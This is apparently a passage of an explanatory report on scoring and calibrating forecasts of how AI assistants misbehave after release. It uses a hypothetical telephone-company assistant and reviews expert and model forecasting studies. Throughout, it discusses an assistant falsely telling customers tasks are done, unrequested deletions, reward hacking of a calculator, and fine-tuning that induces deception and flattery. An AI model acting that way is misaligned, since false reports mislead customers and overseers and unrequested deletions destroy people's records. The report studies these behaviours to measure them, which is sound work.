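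The 4% is not enough to judge by, because it comes from the worst of three groups, and the worst group tends to look worse when there are more groups. But the points at 10% and 90% both show overconfidence. The experts were 90% sure of one outcome in each of these groups, and across the two together they were wrong 9 times in 40, instead of the expected 4. Calibrated experts would make at least that many errors only 1.5% of the time. This is fairly strong evidence of overconfidence if the company had planned to look for it, but weaker if it tried several tests and kept the most striking result.

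Tests on small records also miss real miscalibration. Suppose events the experts call 90% likely happen 80% of the time. With 20 such forecasts, the chance of seeing 15 or fewer events is only 37%, so the test would usually miss the error. The company would need about 70 forecasts at 90% to have an 80% chance of detecting it. It would need about 800 forecasts at 1% to detect a true rate of 2%, and few teams will ever make that many predictions about AI releases.

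### Why a perfect forecaster's error is above zero

People often summarise a reliability diagram in one number, the binned (or expected) calibration error. It is the average distance between the points and the diagonal, weighted by the number of forecasts in each group. For the 50 forecasts it is (20 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.15)/50 = 0.12, or 12 percentage points.

This error can never be negative. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) explains that gaps above the diagonal therefore cannot cancel gaps below it, and any gap that arises by chance adds to the error. *V-ECE* (2026) likewise attributes the positive error of a perfectly calibrated model to noise in the observed frequencies. So the company should compare its 0.12 with the average of 0.066 that perfectly calibrated experts would get on the same 50 forecasts.

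The expected value of the reliability term, which uses squared gaps, can be calculated by hand. If *n* events each have probability *p*, the average squared gap between their observed frequency and *p* is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Multiplying this by the group's share of the 50 forecasts, *n*/50, gives *p*(1 − *p*)/50, whatever the size of the group. Adding the three groups together gives an expected value of (0.09 + 0.25 + 0.09)/50 = 0.0086.

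| Measure | The experts | Average if perfectly calibrated | Chance of a result at least this bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability term | 0.015 | 0.0086 | 16% |
| Binned calibration error | 0.12 | 0.066 | 8% |
| Wrong when 90% sure | 9 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 1.5% |

Chance alone would therefore produce more than half of the experts' reliability term. The results differ because the two measures in the upper rows respond to gaps of any kind, including the large chance gaps in the small group at 50%. Counting mistakes at 90% detects only overconfidence, but does so better than those two measures.

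Sorting forecasts into more groups increases the calibration error expected from chance alone. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), if forecasts are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, a perfect forecaster's expected squared calibration error is roughly the number of groups divided by six times the number of forecasts. With 50 forecasts in ten groups, that is 0.033, more than twice the experts' 0.015. A published calibration error therefore means little without the number of forecasts and groups.

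*Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts through decomposition of the empirical score* warns of a related flaw in the decomposition, which is that it overstates what correcting the forecasts could achieve. The corrected score of 0.187 comes from adjusting the forecasts to match the frequencies in the 50 outcomes, then scoring them on those same outcomes. If the company treats the experts' next 90% forecast as 75%, the improvement will probably be smaller than this score suggests.

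The binned error is also not a proper score. An expert like Ada, who always states the base rate, can get it close to zero without distinguishing one case from another. It is useful for diagnosing a fault, but comparisons between experts should use the Brier or logarithmic score.

### Scoring a rate forecast

A rate forecast has many conversations behind it, so even one can be scored informatively. Williams and colleagues use two measures. For describing results, they prefer the multiplicative error, because what matters in practice is whether a harm turns out to be several times more or less common than expected. For their registered tests, they use the binomial negative log-likelihood, which applies the logarithmic score to every conversation and adds up the results. If *K* of *N* conversations show the behaviour and the forecast rate is *p*, it is

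−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)]

On average, this is lowest when *p* is the true rate, so it is a proper score. With 2,400 false completion reports in a million conversations, the results are:

| Predicted rate | Multiplicative error | Negative log-likelihood | Excess over the lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per 1,000 (the experts) | 1.2x | 16,912.3 | 37.7 |
| 3 per 1,000 (the baseline) | 1.25x | 16,939.2 | 64.6 |
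| 2.4 per 1,000 (exactly right) | 1x | 16,874.6 | 0 |

The experts narrowly beat the baseline on multiplicative error. Their lead on likelihood looks much larger, since a log-likelihood difference of 27 means the outcome was about 500 billion times as probable under their forecast as under the baseline. The ratio is this large because there are a million conversations, and it does not measure the experts' skill. Even if their forecast of 2 per 1,000 were the true rate, it would almost never produce 2,400 reports, because it should give about 2,000, plus or minus 45. Likelihood is good for ranking predictions, but its size is a poor measure of how useful they were.

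The measures differ more when someone combines several behaviours. Suppose the assistant had made one unrequested deletion in the million conversations. The experts' 10% corresponds to a rate of about 1 in 9.5 million, which would have been 9.5 times too low. That error would add only 1.4 to the excess, while the 1.2x error on false completion reports adds 37.7. A company that only added up likelihoods would therefore give little weight to an error about the failure its managers fear most.

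Similarly, in the GPT-5.4 study, the simulation was off by a factor of 2.5 on fabricated facts and 21 on calculator hacking. The error on fabricated facts lowered its likelihood, relative to the no-change guess, about 1.75 times as much as the error on calculator hacking, because fabricated facts were nine times as common in real use.

Multiplicative error has the opposite weakness: it gives every behaviour the same weight, so chance can dominate the results for rare ones. Even if a forecast correctly gives a behaviour's true rate as three cases a month, it will look wrong by a factor of two or more in about 28% of months.

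An uncertain expert should give different numbers under the two measures. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 90% chance that deletions almost never happen, at 1 in 100 million conversations, and a 10% chance that a fault causes them in 100 in a million. The forecast with the best expected likelihood is the average of these beliefs, about 10 in a million. If the company instead averages the logarithm of the multiplicative error, the best forecast is the median, 1 in 100 million, which does not reflect the possible fault at all. Experts therefore need to know before they forecast which measure will apply and whether they should state an average or a median.

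### Scoring intervals

About 80% of an expert's 80% intervals should contain the true value. With 20 intervals, about 16 should contain it, and the probability that 12 or fewer do is 3% if the intervals are independent and calibrated. With five intervals, a count of three would be unremarkable. Roger Cooke's calibration score, which he devised for weighting experts, is also based on counts like these.

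In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) had language models act as a panel of experts and predict how often AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks, given the results of other agents. For the two leading models, the central estimates were off by an average of only 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, but the panel members' "plausibility ranges" contained the true value in just 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. The ranges had no stated probability, so nobody can say how far short they fell, and Lorenz and Fritz advise against reading them as calibrated intervals.

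Counting is easy to cheat. An expert could get exactly 80% by giving a range of 0% to 100% four times out of five and an absurd range the fifth time. The usual remedy is a score that starts with the width of the interval and adds a penalty if the outcome falls outside. For an 80% interval, the penalty is ten times the distance to the nearer end. (In general, the multiplier is 2 divided by the probability that the interval leaves out.)

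The experts' interval for false completion reports was 1 to 4 per 1,000, and the outcome was 2.4, so they score 3, the width of the interval. A cautious colleague who said 0.4 to 10 would also have been right, but would score 9.6. An overconfident one who said 1.9 to 2.1 would score 3.2, which is 0.2 for the width plus 10 × 0.3 for the miss. If the rate had been exactly 2, the overconfident colleague would have had the best score, 0.2, so this score also needs many intervals to be informative. Applying it to the logarithms of the rates would make mistaking a rate of 1 for 2 count as much as mistaking 10 for 20, which is useful when failures differ greatly in frequency.

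When experts state a whole distribution of possible rates, the company can use the continuous ranked probability score, which is popular in meteorology. For every possible threshold, it calculates the Brier score for the forecast that the rate will be below that threshold, then adds up the results. A forecast that puts most of its probability just beside the true rate therefore scores better than one that puts it far away.

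### How a record can mislead

All the tests so far treat forecasts as independent, but predictions about one AI system tend to be wrong together. If the account system times out more often in real use than in the trial, the assistant may make more false completion reports, more duplicate cancellations and more needless transfers to staff. The formula for repeated runs of a scenario applies here too. If 20 forecasts at 90% have a correlation of *ρ* = 0.2, they are worth about four independent ones. The probability of a hit rate of 75% or lower is then 34% (at least one miss in four), compared with 4% for 20 independent forecasts (15 or fewer correct), so the same hit rate is much weaker evidence of overconfidence.

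Shared causes also weaken the test that Williams and colleagues used to compare the simulation with its baselines. For each behaviour, they took the difference between the simulation's likelihood score and the baseline's. If the two methods were equally good, each difference would be as likely to favour one as the other. They therefore reversed the signs of the nine differences in all 512 possible combinations and counted how often the average was at least as favourable to the simulation as the one they observed. In the blind comparison with the challenging prompts, this happened in 3 of the 512 combinations, which gives the p-value of 0.006. But if one fault in the simulation pushes several forecasts in the same direction, the signs are not independent, and the true p-value could be larger.

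Easy questions can make a record look better than it is. Suppose the company adds 50 forecasts that nobody could get wrong, such as a 1% chance that the assistant will start answering every customer in Latin. None of the events happens, so the Brier score falls by half, from 0.202 to 0.101, and the reliability term falls by about half as well. Resolution rises from 0.063 to 0.094 because the forecasts now also separate absurd events from plausible ones. All three measures improve, although the experts are no better at forecasting. Comparing the experts with a sensible baseline reveals this, because the baseline also gets the easy questions right and the total difference between their scores hardly changes.

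Outcomes can also be noisy. Suppose the experts forecast whether the rate of false completion reports will be above 4 per 1,000, and the company grades only 5,000 real conversations to find out. If the true rate is 3.5 per 1,000, there is about a 23% chance that the company will find more than 20 cases and wrongly record that the rate was above 4. It should grade more conversations, or leave such forecasts open until it has enough data to tell whether the rate is above the threshold.

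When the same grader marks both the trial and the deployment, it can hide part of a forecast's error. Williams and colleagues state that their rates are the outputs of fixed measurement procedures, which may be imperfect, so their forecasts predict what the grader will flag. The telephone company's grader catches 80% of real false completion reports and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean conversations. If the true rate is 1.25 per 1,000 in the trial and 2.5 per 1,000 in deployment, the grader reports about 2 and 3 per 1,000. The forecast was wrong by a factor of 2 but appears to have been wrong by a factor of 1.5, because false alarms add about 1 per 1,000 to both rates. To detect the hidden error, staff have to read a random sample of real conversations, including ones the grader passed, and score the forecast again against their own findings.

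The hardest gap to fill is the missing outcomes for models that are never released. The method of Williams and colleagues checks forecasts against real use, so when a forecast of bad behaviour stops a release, nobody learns whether the forecast was right.

Suppose the experts assess 20 versions of the assistant, each with a true 10% chance of a serious failure. They forecast a 5% chance for ten versions and a 40% chance for the other ten. The company releases only the versions with 5% forecasts, and on average one of the ten fails. Judged only on the released versions, the experts appear to underestimate risk by a factor of two. But their average forecast across all 20 versions was 22.5%, more than twice the true chance, because they overestimated the risk of the ten versions that the company didn't release.

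This distortion arises because experts make errors, and the versions whose risk they underestimate are the most likely to pass. It would not arise with perfectly calibrated experts, as long as the company based its release decisions only on their forecasts. If events given 5% happen 5% of the time, that remains true when the company releases only the versions given 5%. Another problem is that the record contains no high forecasts, so it cannot be used to check whether the experts can recognise a dangerous version. The company should at least publish how many forecasts it never scored, and what they were. It can also run some of the stopped versions on later conversations, as it would for a void forecast.

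### When underprediction costs more

Forecasting too few failures is often worse than forecasting too many. If the experts underestimate unrequested deletions, customers lose records that the company may be unable to restore, whereas an overestimate leads the company to delay a release or add a check unnecessarily. The difference is greatest when the harm is severe or irreversible and the precaution is easy to take. For a minor fault, such as asking customers for needless confirmation, delaying the release could do more harm than the fault itself.

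A score that penalises missed failures more than false alarms encourages experts to overstate the risk. Suppose the company multiplies the squared error by ten whenever the event happens. An expert who believes that a deletion has a 10% chance then gets the best expected score by stating 53%. The managers would see 53% and could not tell whether it was a real belief or a response to the penalty. If they then adjusted for the harm from a deletion themselves, they would count it twice. The company's calibration record would also become useless, because events given 53% would happen 10% of the time even when the expert's beliefs were accurate.

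Brier argued that a method of checking forecasts should not influence the forecaster in any undesirable way, but a lopsided penalty does. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, argue that proper scores encourage forecasters to be careful and honest. Waghmare and Ziegel describe proper scores that give more weight to particular outcomes or ranges, so a company can choose one that is sensitive to errors at low probabilities without giving anyone a reason to exaggerate.

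The unequal costs should set the threshold for acting, as in the umbrella example, without changing the forecast. If postponing the release costs the company 1 unit and prevents a deletion that would cost it 20, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%, so an honest forecast of 10% is enough to justify postponing the release. Another company with backups might lose only 5 units from a deletion, so its threshold would be 20% and it could release the same assistant on the same forecast.

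Managers who want a margin of safety when planning around a rate can ask for a high estimate in addition to the central forecast. The experts gave a 10% chance that more than 4 in 1,000 conversations would contain a false completion report. A manager deciding how many staff to have ready for complaints can plan for 4,000 cases in a million conversations, while the experts leave their central forecast at 2,000.

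## How accurate expert predictions about AI have been

The telephone company's experts have no long record yet, so the managers want to know how well other people have predicted AI. The most relevant evidence would be scored expert forecasts of how often a released model would misbehave. The GPT-5.4 study scored forecasts from a simulation, but didn't ask experts for their own judgement. People have made forecasts on related questions, such as how much AI will help someone with a task or how well future models will score on a test.

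### A laboratory trial of AI help for beginners

In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site tested whether language models help beginners with the kind of laboratory work needed to build a virus (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It randomly divided 153 people, most of them undergraduates with little laboratory experience, into two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, and the other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone worked without human guidance for eight weeks. The main outcome was the share of each group that completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

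*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports forecasts made before the results came in. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table gives the median forecasts of the share of participants who would succeed. The biosecurity experts' median was between those of the other two groups.

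| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The result for the AI group is also uncertain, because it comes from only four successes in a group of 77. Its 95% Jeffreys interval runs from about 1.8% to 11.9%. The median forecast of 27% was 5.2 times the observed rate, but given that interval, it could have been 2.3 to 15 times the true rate. Chance does not explain the whole error. If the true rate had been 27%, the probability of four or fewer successes would have been about one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, it would have been only about 0.4%.

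The median forecast of 12% for the internet-only group may have been right, because it falls within the interval for 5 of 76 (2.6% to 13.8%).

The evidence that people overrated the help from AI is also weaker than it appears from the headline numbers. Dividing the overall medians gives a rough forecast that AI would multiply the success rate by about 2.25, though the median forecaster's own ratio may differ. The measured ratio was 0.79, but its 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so 2.25 is still possible. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. The same calculation for the virologists gives a factor of 1.3, close to that estimate, although their predicted success rates were the furthest off. They seem mainly to have misjudged how hard the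 work is for beginners, with or without AI.

The question tests predictions of AI behaviour only indirectly, because the success rate depends on the participants' dexterity, persistence and other sources of help as well as on the models' answers. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful source. The models in the trial also ran without the safety classifiers that block dangerous requests, so even a perfect forecast would not have described the products that the public uses. Asking how often the models recommend the wrong materials would have tested predictions of their behaviour more directly. Hong and colleagues found that the models frequently gave incorrect DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task, but the main forecasts did not cover these errors.

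Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, having seen the results and each other's predictions. For a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models, their median forecast for the AI group was 7%, and half of them forecast between 6% and 7.5%. Only one possible result, 5 of 77, is in that range, and it would occur just 18% of the time even if the true rate were exactly 7%. The forecasters' close agreement therefore doesn't show that they could predict the next result that precisely.

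The forecasters also estimated the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage, a forecast that can't be scored with a trial. After learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

### AI tools for software developers

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial in a more natural setting. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 experienced developers completed 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. A simulated coin toss determined whether AI tools were allowed on each task.

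The researchers described the study design in detail to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts and asked them to predict the result. On average, the economists expected AI to reduce the time per task by 39%, and the machine-learning experts by 38%. The developers in the study expected a 24% reduction. The tasks took 19% longer with AI.

The economists' forecast implied that a task would take 0.61 times as long with AI as without it. The measured ratio was 1.19, about twice the forecast. The 95% interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the true ratio could be between 1.7 and 2.3 times the forecast.

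After the trial, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. Anyone who checked their forecasts by asking them would have concluded that the forecasts were almost perfect. The telephone company would make the same mistake if it counted false completion reports by asking customers whether the assistant had done what they wanted, because a customer who is wrongly told that a task is done has no reason to complain yet.

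The experts were paid for accuracy, but the scoring rule was slightly improper. Each could earn up to $50, or $100 in some cases, and the payment fell as the squared error grew, until it reached zero. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that this floor makes the rule improper, because once the payment is zero, a larger error doesn't reduce it further.

The developers' forecasts for individual tasks were useful even though their average forecast was wrong. Before each task, they predicted how long it would take with and without AI. Predicted and actual times had a correlation of 0.64 for tasks done with AI and 0.59 for tasks done without it. AI did not slow the developers down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time, and the slowdown was larger where they expected less benefit. Like Cora's rain forecasts, their forecasts had some resolution but poor calibration.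 A manager could have used them to choose which tasks to do with AI, but not to estimate how much time it would save.

Later evidence suggests that the tools have improved, although nobody has measured the gain well. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers. Tasks took 18% less time with AI among the ten who had taken part in the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 4% less among the 47 new developers (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. METR believes the true savings are probably larger, because some developers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it.

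The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks where the developers had predicted a large benefit. This is consistent with the first trial, where developers could tell which tasks AI would help with most.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that recent models make developers materially faster, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure the effect reliably. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that people thought AI made them three times as fast, at the median, and raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR's staff reported the smallest increases in value of any group surveyed. METR suspects this is because its staff remember the earlier difference between perceived and measured gains.

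The experts were forecasting the result of a particular trial with the tools of early 2025, so their forecasts were wrong even if AI now saves developers 38% of their time. But in that case their error would be about timing, and we could infer little from it about whether the same experts will overrate the next generation of tools.

This trial is closer to deployment than the laboratory one because the developers were doing work they would have done anyway. The experts still forecast the AI's effect on people. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, which is a closer measure of the system's own behaviour, but the experts did not have to predict that figure.

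### Scores on tests

People have usually underestimated how well AI would score on tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters made predictions about risks to humanity and related technologies. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have answers. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to four AI results that later occurred.

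| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

All four surprises were in the same direction, but they are not independent, because they share a cause: language models improved quickly after 2022.

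The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public (*Introducing LEAP*). In late 2025, the panel predicted the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the median expert forecast as 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. Under the question's rules, the final answer for 2026 cannot be lower than that, so the 2026 forecast will be too low by a factor of at least 2.4.

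A reader commented below the institute's post that this score comes from a set of 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and the best earlier models had solved one each. The 95% interval for 5 out of 15 is about 14% to 58%, so the experts' forecast is at the very edge of the plausible range for the model's underlying ability. But they were asked to predict the published score, and their prediction was wrong.

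An older set of forecasts comes from Metaculus, a website where people make and compare predictions. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed 69 resolved questions about AI. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of relevant publications. Their average logarithmic score (higher is better) was 0.701, worse than the average of 2.17 for all Metaculus questions with a numerical answer.

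Test scores are a weaker guide to a model's behaviour in deployment than either trial, because they measure its abilities rather than its tendencies. A new model might score twice as high as an older one on a programming test and still falsely report that it has finished a task just as often.

### Do experts underrate test scores and overrate practical effects?

In both trials, people expected AI to be more useful than it was, but they underestimated how well models would score on tests. This may be because experts are too slow to revise their view of what models can do and too quick to assume that a capable model will be useful. In biology, for example, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models raised beginners' accuracy on written and coding problems from about 5% to over 17%. The gain in the laboratory was smaller, so an expert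 who relied on the test result would have overestimated how much the models helped there.

There are too few cases to say whether this pattern is real. If the two trials and the three sets of test forecasts (Metaculus, the 2022 tournament and LEAP) count as five cases, each equally likely to go either way, the chance that all five would fit the pattern is 1 in 32. If the three sets of forecasts count as one case, because the same rapid progress surprised everyone, the chance is 1 in 8. Both figures overstate the evidence for the pattern, because the idea came from looking at these same cases. The one set of forecasts about the wider economy doesn't help much either, because Prieto found that the Metaculus predictions of economic indicators were slightly too high, but by an amount small enough to be due to chance.

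The comparison also mixes test performance versus practical usefulness with future versus existing models, because experts predicted how well future models would do on tests but how useful existing models would be in the trials. They might underrate future progress of every kind and overrate the usefulness of current models. Their forecasts for later repeats of the laboratory trial could help to test this explanation, because they concern the practical effects of future models. If far more than 11% of the AI group succeed in a 2030 repeat, the forecasters will have underrated a practical effect.

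The telephone company could test its own experts more directly by asking them, before the next version, to predict both the number of false completion reports in 3,000 simulated conversations and the rate in the first million real ones. Both forecasts would be about the same model and made at the same time. If the experts repeatedly expect too many failures in the trial and too few in real use, the pattern holds for the company's own team.

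For a release decision, overrating a system's usefulness is more worrying than underrating it, because people who think an assistant works better than it does will usually also expect too few failures. But neither trial collected forecasts of a failure rate, so we can't tell from them how large that error would be. It would be wrong to multiply the telephone company's failure forecast of 2 per 1,000 by five just because the laboratory forecast was five times too high.

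### Domain experts and practised forecasters

In the laboratory trial, general forecasting skill seems to have helped people predict the results more than knowledge of the subject did. The superforecasters were closest, and the virologists, who know most about the work, were furthest off. Parry and colleagues also ranked everyone by accuracy on 12 questions about the trial. The top 15 contained ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. A random selection of 15 people would have excluded all 17 virologists only about 1.5% of the time.

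Parry and colleagues are cautious about this comparison. None of the differences between groups that they tested was statistically significant at the 5% level. The closest to significance was between the virologists and everyone else in their forecasts for the AI group (p = 0.065). When they repeatedly resampled the forecasters, the three groups stayed in the same order more than 75% of the time. They describe the order as robust, but it could have been different in up to a quarter of the samples. All 12 questions were about one trial, so someone who tended to give low numbers would have done well on most of them.

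On the four AI results from the 2022 tournament, the domain experts did better than the superforecasters. They gave an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, compared with the superforecasters' 9.7%. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The difference between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations and was not statistically significant.

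The tournament's forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, whereas they underestimated progress in AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Plants that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

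In all of these cases, the domain experts expected more success or faster change than the superforecasters did. In LEAP, too, experts usually predict more progress than superforecasters when the two groups disagree. The experts were therefore closer when AI advanced quickly, and the superforecasters were closer when hydrogen stayed expensive and beginners struggled in the laboratory. Which group looks more accurate depends largely on which questions are scored, and these studies cannot show which group would better predict an AI system's failures.

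In the tournament, individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Many questions about a new version of a telephone assistant would also be of these kinds. The individual forecasters still did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

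Combining forecasts helped more than choosing between the groups. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend.

Forecasts of social-science experiments show a similar pattern. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked academic experts how much effort people would put into a simple task under 15 incentives and psychological treatments. The average forecast was close to the results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts. Experts with a higher academic rank or more citations were no more accurate. The researchers could compare forecasters across many treatments with the same measure of success, whereas the two AI trials each produced one main result.

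In the tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions also had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risk of disaster by 2100. Their short-term accuracy therefore gives little reason to prefer a high or a low estimate.

### AI systems as forecasters of AI

People who build AI systems can be wrong about why they work. *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) describes an agent that follows the scientific method, with separate steps for making a hypothesis, predicting the result and comparing the two. The agent wrote a successful program for finding patterns in DNA. Smith then registered an experiment to measure what the steps contributed. Seven of the ten versions tested did no better than repeated, independent attempts by the same model, and the full version did worse while using seven to eight times as much computation. A developer's explanation of past success may therefore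 be a poor basis for a forecast, although one surprising result doesn't measure calibration.

Language models can make hundreds of such predictions with little effort, so their accuracy is easier to measure. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) collected 288 ideas for changing a machine-learning program and measured how each one changed the program's score. They then gave five models the program, its score and the proposed change, and asked for the new score. Half of the ideas were attempts to make the score worse, so a model that always predicted an improvement would not have done well.

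The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction correctly for 82% of the ideas. Its predictions had an *R*² of 0.49 with the outcomes, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. GPT-6 Astra's *R*² was 0.38 overall, but ranged from 0.02 to 0.81 depending on the task. A forecaster with a good average can therefore still predict very poorly on some tasks.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate the size of the changes. For example, when ideas improved the score by 2 standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted an average improvement of about 1.2 standard deviations. But any forecaster who cannot foresee everything will seem to underestimate changes when someone selects the cases with the largest outcomes. A weather forecaster who never gives rain more than a 60% chance, even on days when it pours, can still be perfectly calibrated.

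Someone acting on a forecast needs the opposite comparison, the average real change when the model predicts a change of a given size. This can be calculated from the published numbers. The slope of the line that predicts outcomes from forecasts is *R*² divided by the slope that Bansal and colleagues report. For Opus 5.5, this is 0.49/0.61 ≈ 0.8, so when it predicts an improvement of 1 standard deviation, the real improvement is about 0.8 standard deviations on average. The same calculation gives 0.6 to 0.7 for the other four models, so by this standard the predictions were somewhat too large.

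*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests predictions of misbehaviour, whereas the experiments above test how well a program performs. Developers often fine-tune a model on a small set of examples, and examples with a narrow flaw can make it behave badly in unrelated situations. The paper tests whether a forecaster can predict this before the training. Each question names a model, a set of training examples and a kind of misbehaviour, such as deception or flattery, and the forecaster gives the probability that training will clearly increase it. The benchmark has over 5,000 questions, and the test uses 426 of them, about five models stronger than those in the training data.

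Leading models did poorly when they only read the material and gave a probability that misbehaviour would increase. Chen and colleagues scored forecasters by AUROC, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where misbehaviour increased than to one where it did not. Guessing gives 0.5, and the 17 models scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models that forecast their own behaviour scored 0.448, so they showed no advantage in predicting how training would change them.

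The method that Chen and colleagues propose breaks the prediction into parts. Suppose the telephone company plans to fine-tune its assistant on 1,000 old chats in which staff sometimes wrote "done" too early. To predict whether this will make the assistant more deceptive, the method uses four numbers:

1. How often training increased deception in earlier experiments with other models and data.
2. How strongly and consistently the chats encourage deception, according to language models that inspect them.
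3. The highest such rating for any kind of misbehaviour, because flawed examples often have broad effects.
4. How often the assistant already chooses deceptive answers before the training.

Logistic regression, a standard formula, combines these numbers into a probability, using weights from experiments with weaker models. In practice, the result depends almost entirely on the third number.

The table compares this method with three others. Misbehaviour increased in about 22% of the test cases, so a forecaster who always predicted a 22% chance of an increase would get a Brier score of 0.22 × 0.78 ≈ 0.172.

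| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposed method | 0.801 | 0.134 |
| Open model trained on past outcomes | 0.682 | 0.165 |
| Always 22% | 0.5 | 0.172 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four numbers | 0.785 | 0.206 |

The decomposed method's Brier score is about 22% lower than the constant forecast's. This improvement is real, but much smaller than the improvement over always predicting 50%.

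When GPT-5.6 Sol had the same four numbers, it separated the cases almost as well as the decomposed method. But its Brier score was worse than the constant forecast's, because its poor calibration outweighed what it gained from resolution. As with Cora's forecasts, a record of past outcomes could correct its calibration.

The 426 questions are not independent because they share five models and a limited number of training sets. Chen and colleagues compared AI forecasters with each other and with simple rules, but not with human experts.

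These forecasts are closer to the telephone company's problem than forecasts of time savings or test scores, because they predict a model's tendency to misbehave. However, Chen and colleagues tested for an increase in misbehaviour by giving each model 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one bad answer, and a model that picks the bad answer on a test may not do the same thing in a conversation. When they used the forecasts to remove harmful training examples, the models usually did better on the multiple-choice questions, but the benefit was unclear in longer simulated conversations. They suggest training future forecasters on the results of behavioural audits or replayed conversations instead.

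## Choosing, questioning and weighting experts

The telephone company saw no unrequested deletions in its trial of version 2, but its experts gave a 10% chance of at least one in the first million conversations. Suppose three experts answered privately with 5%, 10% and 40%, and the company registered the middle answer. Whether 10% was a sensible estimate depends on whom the company asked, how it asked them and how it combined their answers.

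### What judgement adds to the counts

The trial records only how the assistant handled the testers' requests. Experts have to estimate how much worse it will do with real customers and a real account system, which failures the testers never thought to provoke, and how customers will behave once they know what the assistant can do. One person is unlikely to know enough about all three.

The best people to ask about the gap between trial and use are those who compared the two for earlier versions. The company can ask them how many times higher the rate of false completion reports will be in real use than in the trial. Call-centre staff and the engineers who maintain the account system are more likely to know about failures that the trial missed, because they deal with rejected changes and unusual accounts every day. Fraud investigators can say how use might change, for example if people discover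 that the assistant asks fewer questions than staff do before cancelling a contract.

Splitting a question lets each person answer the part they know about. A call-centre clerk may know that about 200 in a million conversations involve a customer with two accounts under the same name, and an engineer may think there is a 6% chance that version 2 mixes up such accounts. If it does, at least one wrong deletion is almost certain across those 200 conversations. The chance of a wrong deletion from this fault alone is therefore about 6%, which neither person could have worked out on their own.

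Experts should also state which adjustments their estimates already include. If they have raised a rate because the simulated customers were unrealistic, and the managers then widen it by a factor of five for the same reason, the company has adjusted for the same problem twice.

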